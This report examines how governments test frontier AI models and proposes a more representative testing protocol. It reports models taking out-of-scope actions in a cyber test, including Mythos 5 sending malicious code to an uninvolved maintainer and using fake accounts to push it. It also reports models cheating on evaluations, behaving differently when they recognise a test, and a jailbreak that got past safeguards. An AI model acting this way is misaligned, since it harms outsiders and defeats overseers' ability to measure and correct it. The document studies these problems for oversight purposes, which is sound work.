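CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

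The center has also moved closer to the president's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story from The Information, reported in October that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By that account, the Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center.

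Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others replied that the White House connection could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right. A center with $10 million and no permanent director would benefit from a powerful sponsor, and companies may take a request from the White House more seriously than one from a small office in the Commerce Department. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a result, but outsiders couldn't detect a change to a result the center didn't publish.

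In June the administration told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), which cites an account based on several unnamed people. Congress began asking about the lack of reports in August. The center has continued to publish some research, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped. NIST's list of the center's publications includes later tests of three Chinese models, advice on handling incidents during AI training, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027. The list shows no report from 2026 devoted to an American model.

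### Testing Chinese models without an invitation

The center doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model, because it can download the model itself. It published its first tests of DeepSeek's models in 2025, and then a test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It published reports on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, and later a report on GLM-5.3.

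CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed of these, and it deals well with several of the problems that affect NIST's face tests. The center downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. It chose a compressed version to match the one Z.ai appeared to serve to its own users. It then repeated two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check that it had set the model up correctly. The center warned that Z.ai's own online service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

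The report also checked a claim that Z.ai had made about its product. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a programming test that the center had written itself and kept private, the model did much worse than the older Opus 4.6. These are four of the scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
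|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Programming, private test (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking, building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking, set challenges (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public programming test and by 36 on the private one, in which models rewrite a program in another language. The difference could arise because GLM-5.2 was tuned to the public test or because it is weak at this kind of rewriting, and the scores alone can't show which.

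The center judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a US model released six months earlier, and similar in hacking to one released four months earlier. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software.

UK AISI joined the center for the next evaluation, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They published it on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their usual tests. One was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models.

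With only ten attempts, the difference between six and seven successes isn't meaningful, but one success against seven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time if the models were equally good. The gap was clearer on the exploit-building test. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models managed it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

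Published results also let readers find discrepancies that they could not see in a classified table. The joint report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while the center's own report gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. Different settings probably explain the gap, which is too small to change any conclusion.

### When only the uninvited results are public

Of the companies in the table, five have agreements but are not the subject of a recent report, and three are the subject of published reports but have no known agreement. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia appear to have neither. The center's publications therefore provide the most information about companies that never asked for a test.

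Publishing only some results can mislead even if every published number is right. Suppose the center tests five American models and five Chinese ones, and two in each group fail a test of safeguards. If it publishes only the Chinese results, the public sees two Chinese failures and may conclude that American models don't fail. This selection effect arises after testing, when somebody decides which results to release.

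The center publishes some American results for comparison with Chinese models. But all the American models in the GLM-5.2 report's main table of scores come from OpenAI and Anthropic, with none from Google, Microsoft or xAI. The center also chooses its comparisons to show how far a Chinese model lags, not to examine an American model's faults. Politicians may then simplify the results further. When the center published its DeepSeek tests in 2025, NIST's announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

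Still, the center's findings don't read like advertising. The center found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking attempts better than other Chinese open-weight models and matched the American models on several mathematics and science tests. The British testers also endorsed the Kimi K3 results. The doubt is about what the center doesn't publish.

There are good reasons to treat the two groups differently. A report on an unreleased model's hacking skills could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker, and companies might stop handing over models without safeguards if they expected the results to be published. Attackers can already use an open-weight model, so a public warning adds little risk and helps the people defending networks. These reasons justify withholding a good deal of detail, but they are much less convincing as grounds for withholding the names of released models that the government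 has tested.

Secrecy also makes a missing score less informative. In the face recognition tests, a buyer could become suspicious of a vendor with no score because its competitors had scores. If the government publishes no scores, buyers can't use them to tell careful developers from careless ones. Developers sometimes summarize government tests in the documents they release with a model, but they choose which findings to mention, much as IDEMIA chose which NIST rankings to announce.

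### Britain relies on consent too

British law gives UK AISI no power to demand a closed model, so it also depends on companies' cooperation. The detailed terms of its access do not appear to be public. Yet in late 2024, in some of the more open testing on record, it and its US counterpart jointly tested one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results, naming the models. Those reports show that a government can publish a pre-deployment test of an invited company's model without driving the company away, at least when the models are less dangerous than today's.

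UK AISI also tests open-weight models on its own initiative. It said it chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model in hacking at the time of its release. Testing the likely leaders is the quickest way to learn the most an attacker could do with a downloaded model, but it provides little information about the average open-weight model.

In September 2026 the United States reportedly asked to be the first to test new models. If companies agree and keep their release dates, British testers would have less time before release. They might also receive a version that the developer had already changed in response to American findings. Those changes would be good for users, but the two governments would then have tested different versions, so any disagreement between their results would be harder to interpret.

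### The European Union can compel access

The European Commission is the only one of these bodies that can insist on testing a closed model. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models on the European market, to check that the provider complies with the law or to investigate serious risks. It can request access to the model through its API or to its source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

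A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for smaller developers. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to the CAISI report, so its maximum fine would be roughly a sixth of its revenue rather than 3%.

These powers apply to American and Chinese providers alike, and a company can't avoid them by declining an invitation. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside it. The Act also obliges officials to protect trade secrets, so compulsory access won't necessarily lead to public results. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have announced no completed evaluation and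 no fine under these powers. For now, the public still learns about closed frontier models from government testing only when companies agree to be tested.

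## How a frontier model under test differs from the model in use

A government with access to a frontier model may still be testing something different from what people use. The tester often gets an unfinished version, runs it with some safeguards off, and stops after a set number of days or attempts. These differences can make the model look more or less dangerous, depending on what the tester is measuring. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a network. Alignment tests measure whether it acts as intended and stays within its instructions. Safeguard tests measure how well the product refuses or blocks dangerous requests.

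### Several versions under one name

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview improved enough in about a month to overturn one of UK AISI's findings. UK AISI measures hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. On its first test, Mythos Preview could not finish a range called Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. UK AISI cautioned that this was weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. UK AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that it was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it finished the other range in 6 of 10.

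Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so a customer who checked only the name would have assumed the first result was current. Capability tests of an early version usually understate the risk, because further training mostly makes models more capable.

In alignment tests the bias is probably in the opposite direction, since developers also use that time to correct bad behavior. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions and that the final model was "greatly improved". Anthropic added that reckless and deceptive behavior had not disappeared completely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations'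 real systems during tests. One involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so it is weak evidence about the version customers received.

A developer's own staff may use an early version of a model before its public release. Anthropic has introduced a 24-hour alignment review before staff can use a new model widely as an agent. A government test of the released model would come too late to cover the version those staff were using.

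UK AISI states when it has tested an unfinished model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, for example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Readers can tell from that label that the released model may differ, but not how much Anthropic changed before release.

### Testing without safeguards

NIST explained in May 2026 that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can examine national security risks thoroughly. If a model refuses to write an attack program, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have written one. Testing without safeguards measures capability better, but it overstates how much harmful help an ordinary customer could get and doesn't show how well the product's safeguards work.

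If a model without safeguards completes 60% of a set of harmful tasks, and the product's safeguards block nine out of ten such requests, the product completes about 6%. Governments need both figures. The 60% is what a thief with a stolen copy could achieve, and the 6% applies only if the safeguards hold against people who work hard to defeat them. Assuming they will hold would be optimistic, since UK AISI announced in February 2026 an automated technique that gets past even the best-defended systems.

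In July 2026, a UK AISI test with some safety filters disabled affected real people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes "deliberately permissive conditions", which also included open internet access. Between July 25 and 28, UK AISI ran seven models 122 times in total on two cyber ranges. In ten of those runs, models took 19 actions on the real internet that were outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test, then created fake accounts to press for its approval. The maintainer never approved it, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

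Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. This is a poor estimate of how often it would do so in ordinary use, because the task was to attack a network and some of the instructions mistakenly put the intended route off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with such instructions. The Record reported that UK AISI acknowledged its choices had "to some degree" enabled the behavior.

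The test lacked safeguards, which made it closer to what Mythos 5's few customers have than to what the public uses. Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, has classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5, a restricted model, ships without these classifiers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Computing budget, tools and attempts

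Even with the right version and no safeguards, a model's capability score depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools, computing budget and further training to bring out what the model can do. Too little elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

UK AISI ran its ranges with a budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and UK AISI expected more tokens to raise its performance. The result is therefore a lower bound on what a well-funded attacker could get from the model.

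A limited budget can also distort comparisons between models. In UK AISI's results, the lines for two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, stop at 10 million tokens, while the newer model's line continues to ten times that budget. Comparing the ends of the lines therefore mixes the effect of a larger budget with the effect of greater skill. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the limits changed both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the leading models seemed to be improving.

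The number of attempts matters as well. An attacker may need only one success, so the relevant figure can be the chance that at least one of several attempts works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The rates in this table match three results on UK AISI's ranges, where Kimi K3 finished one attack in 1 of 10 attempts and the newer Mythos Preview finished the two ranges in 3 and 6 of 10:

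| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 3 attempts | In 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 60% | 94% | over 99.9% |

If a model can finish a range 30% of the time, a tester who makes only three attempts will see no successes about a third of the time, and might report that the model can't do it. Even with ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Real attempts also aren't fully independent, since a model that makes a mistake about a network once may well repeat it.

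The effect of tool access is harder to measure. UK AISI used to give models internet access by default in its hacking tests, but stopped after the July incident. Stopping was surely right, but real attackers have internet access, so tests without it may underestimate what they could do. No published comparison appears to show by how much.

Cheating, by contrast, raises scores. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking capability evaluations. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, studied agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's results, 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. At that rate, a model with a reported success rate of 50% would have succeeded honestly in only 42% of its attempts. It might have solved some of the tasks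 it cheated on anyway, so its true ability would lie somewhere between 42% and 50%.

### Days, weeks and months

Less time generally means less elicitation and fewer chances to notice something odd, so short access tends to lower the measured risk. Few companies or governments publish how long testers get. These are some of the periods on record, not all of which involve government testers:

| Kind of access | Length |
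|---|---|
| Anthropic's alignment review before wide internal use of a new model | 1 day |
| US government access before release to trusted partners, under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days |
| METR's study of agents at four companies, February 16 to March 16, 2026 | 28 days |
| METR's first agreement with Anthropic to investigate the hacking incidents | 56 days |

Standard tests can be quick to run. UK AISI did its 122 runs in four days. Explaining unexpected behavior takes much longer. On October 23, UK AISI published its analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked a stranger's project, 87 days after its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Similarly unexpected behavior in a 30-day review would probably still be unexplained when the model came out.

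Anthropic's first search for similar incidents was quick because the company wanted to disclose problems soon. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, including the January case with the early version of Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic had all its own records and still took about seven months to find the January incident. An outside tester with a few weeks and partial access would have been much less likely to find it.

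### When the model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Signs of it may appear in the model's written reasoning, or researchers may find them only inside the network. An alignment test tends to underestimate risk if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, and a capability test would underestimate ability if the model held back.

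In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models transcripts of both and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the test transcript the higher probability about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored 92%.

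For Anthropic's 2026 figures, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript from a behavioral audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 32% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

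The two sets of figures can't form a trend, because Needham and colleagues asked models to classify transcripts, while Anthropic looked for effects on how models behaved. Anthropic's percentages also come only from audits, where a model that suspects a test is always right, so they don't show how often it would wrongly suspect one while working for a customer. cheema objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how to adjust the results for the 43% of audits that test recognition affected.

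### UK AISI replays the July incident

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that soon after the July incident, UK AISI's researchers were not yet sure when Mythos 5 had understood that it was acting in the real world. In its reasoning, the model had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have believed they were part of the exercise.

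In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted Mythos 5 from just before it submitted the malicious code. Another program simulated the internet, so nobody could come to harm. On long tasks a model works from a summary of what it has done so far, and the researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it went back to the task, it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

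A mistaken belief therefore can't fully explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They had no data on how Anthropic trained the model, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

They then gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also looked at the main reason each model gave when it stopped short:

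| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

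Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, though it identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. Anthropic suggested that better training might have contributed to the improvement, while UK AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they had recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum.

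### Why a good result is ambiguous

A simple calculation shows why the attack rates alone can't settle this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and in 1% of those it recognizes as tests. If a is the share of test runs it recognizes, the tester will measure a rate of a × 1% + (1 − a) × 20%:

| Test runs the model recognizes | Misbehavior the tester measures | Misbehavior when it believes the situation is real |
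|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.6% | 20% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 20% |
| 90% | 2.9% | 20% |

The measured rate falls by 85% between the first row and the last, and nothing has changed for customers. A model that really had improved could produce the same 2.9%. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would help a little, but the gap between 2% and 45% for Mythos 5 suggests that models may not mention everything they could infer. (Being asked may also have put the idea into the model's head.)

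Another explanation for GPT-5.5's score of zero is practical obstacles, which were the main reason it stopped. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked. The next two OpenAI models in the table attacked in 7% and 32% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think growing capability might partly explain the rise.

Even if a vendor doesn't tune its model to the test, a frontier model can detect signs of a test and respond to them without anyone at the company intending it or knowing. Volkswagen's diesel cars, by contrast, ran software that someone had written to detect an emissions test. Comparing cryptographic hashes of the tested and deployed files would not help, because the files could be identical. Changing the test conditions, which exposed the Volkswagen cars, works less well when testers don't know which details the model is reacting to.

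A different suspicion can make the measured risk too high. A model may think the internet services it reaches are simulated, conclude that nobody can get hurt, and attack more freely than it would if it thought they were real. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Its attack rate of 32% might therefore be lower on the real internet, although the attacks went beyond its instructions regardless of what it believed.

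Testers shouldn't dismiss a bad result because the model said the situation was fake. In July, Mythos 5 made a similar claim about a real person while attacking that person's project. UK AISI recommends treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Its researchers are less confident about good behavior from models that recognize a test, so a bad result is currently more informative than a good one.

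### Evidence the public didn't see

Developers also choose which of their findings outsiders can read. Anthropic publishes redacted versions of its risk reports, but METR has read fuller versions, including an unredacted version of the report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, which it reviewed in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR could therefore compare what Anthropic knew with what the public saw, which very few outsiders can do.

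In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples missing from the public version, they believed Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

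Anthropic could veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made small changes in response to the company's comments but changed no conclusions. The review's critical findings suggest that Anthropic did not use its veto to protect its image. But the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so they depended on what the company had chosen to include.

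Another METR review found a smaller gap between the public and private reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report said the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". One indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But saying the factor is below two gives readers a different impression from saying it is about two and possibly higher.

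METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after that date. By November 12, Anthropic had released results for Mythos 5.2. A careful outside review can therefore be out of date when it appears. A similar mismatch can arise when NIST has tested newer software than the version a police force uses.

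In both reviews, the August report looked somewhat worse with the withheld material included. Two sections of one company's report are too small a sample to show that redactions always hide bad news, and companies also withhold details that would help attackers or competitors.

### Where the comparison with face recognition breaks down

NIST's record raises questions about coverage, versions and selective publicity that apply almost unchanged to frontier models. The error rates do not carry over as easily, because NIST tests fixed software on a narrow task and, apart from some wrong labels, knows whether two photographs show the same person.

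Many tasks for frontier models have no answer key. To study models' excuses for attacking, Järviniemi and colleagues had to make their own list of 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. Another team might have chosen a somewhat different list and obtained different rates. Two governments can therefore test the same model and disagree without either making a mistake.

A frontier model is also harder to define as a single system than a face recognition product, which has a version and a threshold. A frontier model can behave quite differently depending on its safeguards, tools, instructions and computing budget, and customers choose several of these themselves. A coverage table with one row per model would list a model as tested even if the government tested it as a chatbot and most customers run it as an agent with access to their files.

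The biggest difference is that nobody has agreed on what population of tasks a frontier model should be tested against. A state can count its police forces' face searches, find out what share used mugshots, and weight the test results to match. No one has a comparable list for a model that writes programs, answers medical questions and drafts letters, and the mix changes as people find new uses. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 far more on one kind of programming than on another, and both measurements can be correct. To say how far behind GLM-5.2 is at programming in general, someone would have to decide how much each kind of work counts, which they couldn't work out from a log as a state can with face searches.

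## Design choices for a more representative frontier test

Nobody can list every task people give frontier models, but a government could list the models and choose which to test by a rule that developers don't control. A workable protocol has eight steps. Some need a new law, but a testing center could start several others immediately.

### Step 1: List the models

The tester starts with a register of versions, not product names, since two versions of Mythos Preview got different results under one name. Each entry needs the date the developer's staff began using the version, the release date if there is one, who has access, roughly how much they use it, and how capable it is. An invented register for hacking tests shows why the last two items both matter:

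| Model | Users | Share of all use | Rank in hacking ability | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public | 60% | 3rd | Yes |
| B | Public | 32% | 4th | Yes |
| C | Selected companies | 7% | 2nd | No |
| D | Developer's own staff | 1% | 1st | No |

The tested models account for 92% of use, but nobody has tested the two models that could do the most damage. The tester should therefore publish both the share of use it covered and the number of the most capable models it tested.

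The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create part of such a register. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the version introduced in July, the act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers would have to register, and all frontier developers would publish a report with each new or substantially modified model they release. The registrations and reports would together identify most released models. They would not show how much people use each one, and an internal model might appear only if its developer reported a catastrophic risk from it.

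Company size is easy to verify, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. The bill's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Z.ai, which had $105 million in revenue in 2025, would almost certainly be exempt from them, although its GLM-5.2 was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model in hacking.

Usage figures are commercially sensitive, so companies could report them in bands, such as 1% to 5% of all use. The register has failed if an unlisted model appears in an incident report or a lawsuit.

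### Step 2: Decide who must take part

A government can invite companies, refuse to buy from those that decline, or require testing by law.

Invitations cost the least, and they have already given the US center access to unreleased models. But Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that companies can withdraw at any time. A company would be most tempted to withdraw when it expected a bad result.

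Federal agencies could make testing a condition of purchase in their contracts. This would put pressure on any company that wants federal customers, much as contracts that require a NIST result bring vendors into the face recognition tests. It would have little effect on a company that sells mainly to consumers, and it wouldn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

Only a legal duty to submit models would cover every vendor, and Sexton argues for one partly on grounds of equal treatment. On June 12, 2026, the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton says the directive followed a report from another company, not a systematic evaluation. That company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and told officials who had played no part in the earlier safety evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which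 Sexton considers similarly capable, received no such order. If every comparable model had to undergo the same test, outsiders could at least see whether the government had a reason for treating two companies differently.

The most serious objection is that compulsion may end candid cooperation. Developers now give testers models with safeguards removed, and their engineers can help testers get the most out of those models. A company under a legal duty might provide only the access the law requires and refer all other questions to its lawyers. This could well happen, and it would do the most harm when a model behaved unexpectedly and testers needed help explaining why.

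Companies already have to worry that being frank in a voluntary test could provoke a sudden order. A law could require what is easy to specify, such as a version of the model without safeguards and a minimum number of days for testing, and leave informal advice to a separate confidential channel. Similarly, American pilots can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, while the Federal Aviation Administration keeps its power to inspect.

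Sexton acknowledges two further drawbacks of giving the job to a government agency. Regulators can take years to make a decision, while new models come out every few months, and a White House that controls releases could use that power for reasons other than safety. The second drawback comes mainly from the power to block a model, and Congress could require every developer to accept testing while still making blocking difficult. Under the July FRONTIER Act, for example, a provisional order to restrict a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The developer could request a hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and could also go to court.

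Mandatory testing also depends on having enough testers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If developers release 20 model versions a year and the center can test eight thoroughly, testing all 20 would mean giving each 40% of the effort a thorough test needs. It would be better to require every developer to accept a test if chosen. The center could then always test the few most capable models and choose its other tests at random from the remaining models. A growing queue, or tests that get shorter every year, would show that the center had too few staff to meet the requirement.

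### Step 3: Fix the version

Before a test, the developer and the tester should record exactly what is being tested. For a chatbot or an agent, they should record a separate hash or version number for the model's weights (its trained parameters), the instructions the company adds to every conversation, the safety filters and the tools. The developer can compute the hashes on its own computers while an official watches, so the weights never have to leave the building.

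But a hash taken on the day of the test doesn't show what the company's servers run six months later. The company should also give notice of changes, and somebody has to decide which changes require it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write criteria for what counts as a substantial modification of a model. Criteria based only on further training would miss many changes. Switching off a filter, for example, takes no training but could change what customers can get from the product more than weeks of training would. But requiring notice of every small repair would overwhelm the testers with paperwork.

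The tester can also buy ordinary accounts, as the government buys crash-test cars from dealers, to check whether the public service performs like the version the vendor submitted. It gives both the same harmless problems. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the tester has to compare success rates, not individual answers. If the submitted version solves 70 of 100 problems and the public service solves 50, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of 70 to 66 could easily be.

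These accounts are cheap, but companies generally forbid requests involving dangerous problems and may close the accounts that send them. The testing agreement should permit these requests in advance without identifying the accounts, so that the company can't treat them specially. If the company then blocks an account for sending hacking requests, the tester learns something about the safeguards.

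### Step 4: Register each test before running it

Medical researchers register clinical trials publicly before starting them, which makes it harder to quietly drop a trial when the result is disappointing. A frontier tester could register its tests in the same way. Each entry would list the model version, tasks, settings, number of runs and due date for results. If a model's existence is secret, the tester could seal the entry until the model is released and publish only a hash of it, which would expose any later change to the entry.

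Registration constrains the government too. Without it, an agency that disliked a result could change the settings, run the test again and report only the second result.

The cap on attempts needs some thought because a frontier developer, unlike a face recognition vendor, may want a low score if its model would face delay or restrictions above a certain level of hacking ability. Suppose a model is above that level but has a 20% chance of scoring below it by luck in any one test. If the developer can try three times and report only the lowest score, the chance that this score falls below the level is 49% (1 − 0.8³). With ten tries, it is 89%.

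The center could test up to two versions of each model per release and keep both results on record. A developer that fixed a real fault after the first test could show this in the second. Giving developers only coarse feedback between the tests, as in the Ladder, would make it harder for them to adjust the model to the tasks. Honest developers who need a third try would face some delay. If the center registered twelve tests and published only nine results by their due dates, readers could see that three were missing and ask about them.

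### Step 5: Keep some tasks unused

The center already has one private programming test, PortBench, but such tests are hard to keep private when the model is closed. The tester normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. The alternative is to copy the model to government servers, but that creates another place from which a thief could steal the weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets.

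Keeping the test tasks secret from the company conflicts with keeping a closed model's weights secret from the tester. One compromise is to test on the company's premises, on disconnected machines that the tester controls. Another is a contractual ban on recording the tasks, which is cheap, but compliance is hard to verify. The safest option is to treat a task as used up once it has been run on any closed model, but this is also the most expensive, because skilled people have to build each cyber range. Open-weight models avoid the problem because testers can run them on their own computers.

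The tester checks for tuning by comparing scores on used tasks and unused reserve tasks, with an older model as a control. Suppose a new model gets 80% on tasks the center has used for a year and 60% on the reserve tasks. An older open-weight model, finished before either set existed, gets 50% and 45%. The older model's five-point drop suggests that the reserve tasks are slightly harder, which leaves about 15 points of the new model's 20-point drop unexplained. The cause could be tuning, or the used tasks may have happened to suit the new model.

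The reserve has to be fairly large for this to work. With 40 tasks, the standard error of a 60% score is about 8 points, so the 15-point gap would be only suggestive. With 400 tasks, the standard error would be about 2.4 points.

### Step 6: Publish a standard elicitation budget

With each score, the tester should publish the number of tokens and attempts it allowed, the tools it provided and whether the model's safeguards were on. It can give every model the same budget, which makes comparisons fair, or try to get the best possible score from each model, which comes closer to what a determined attacker would do.

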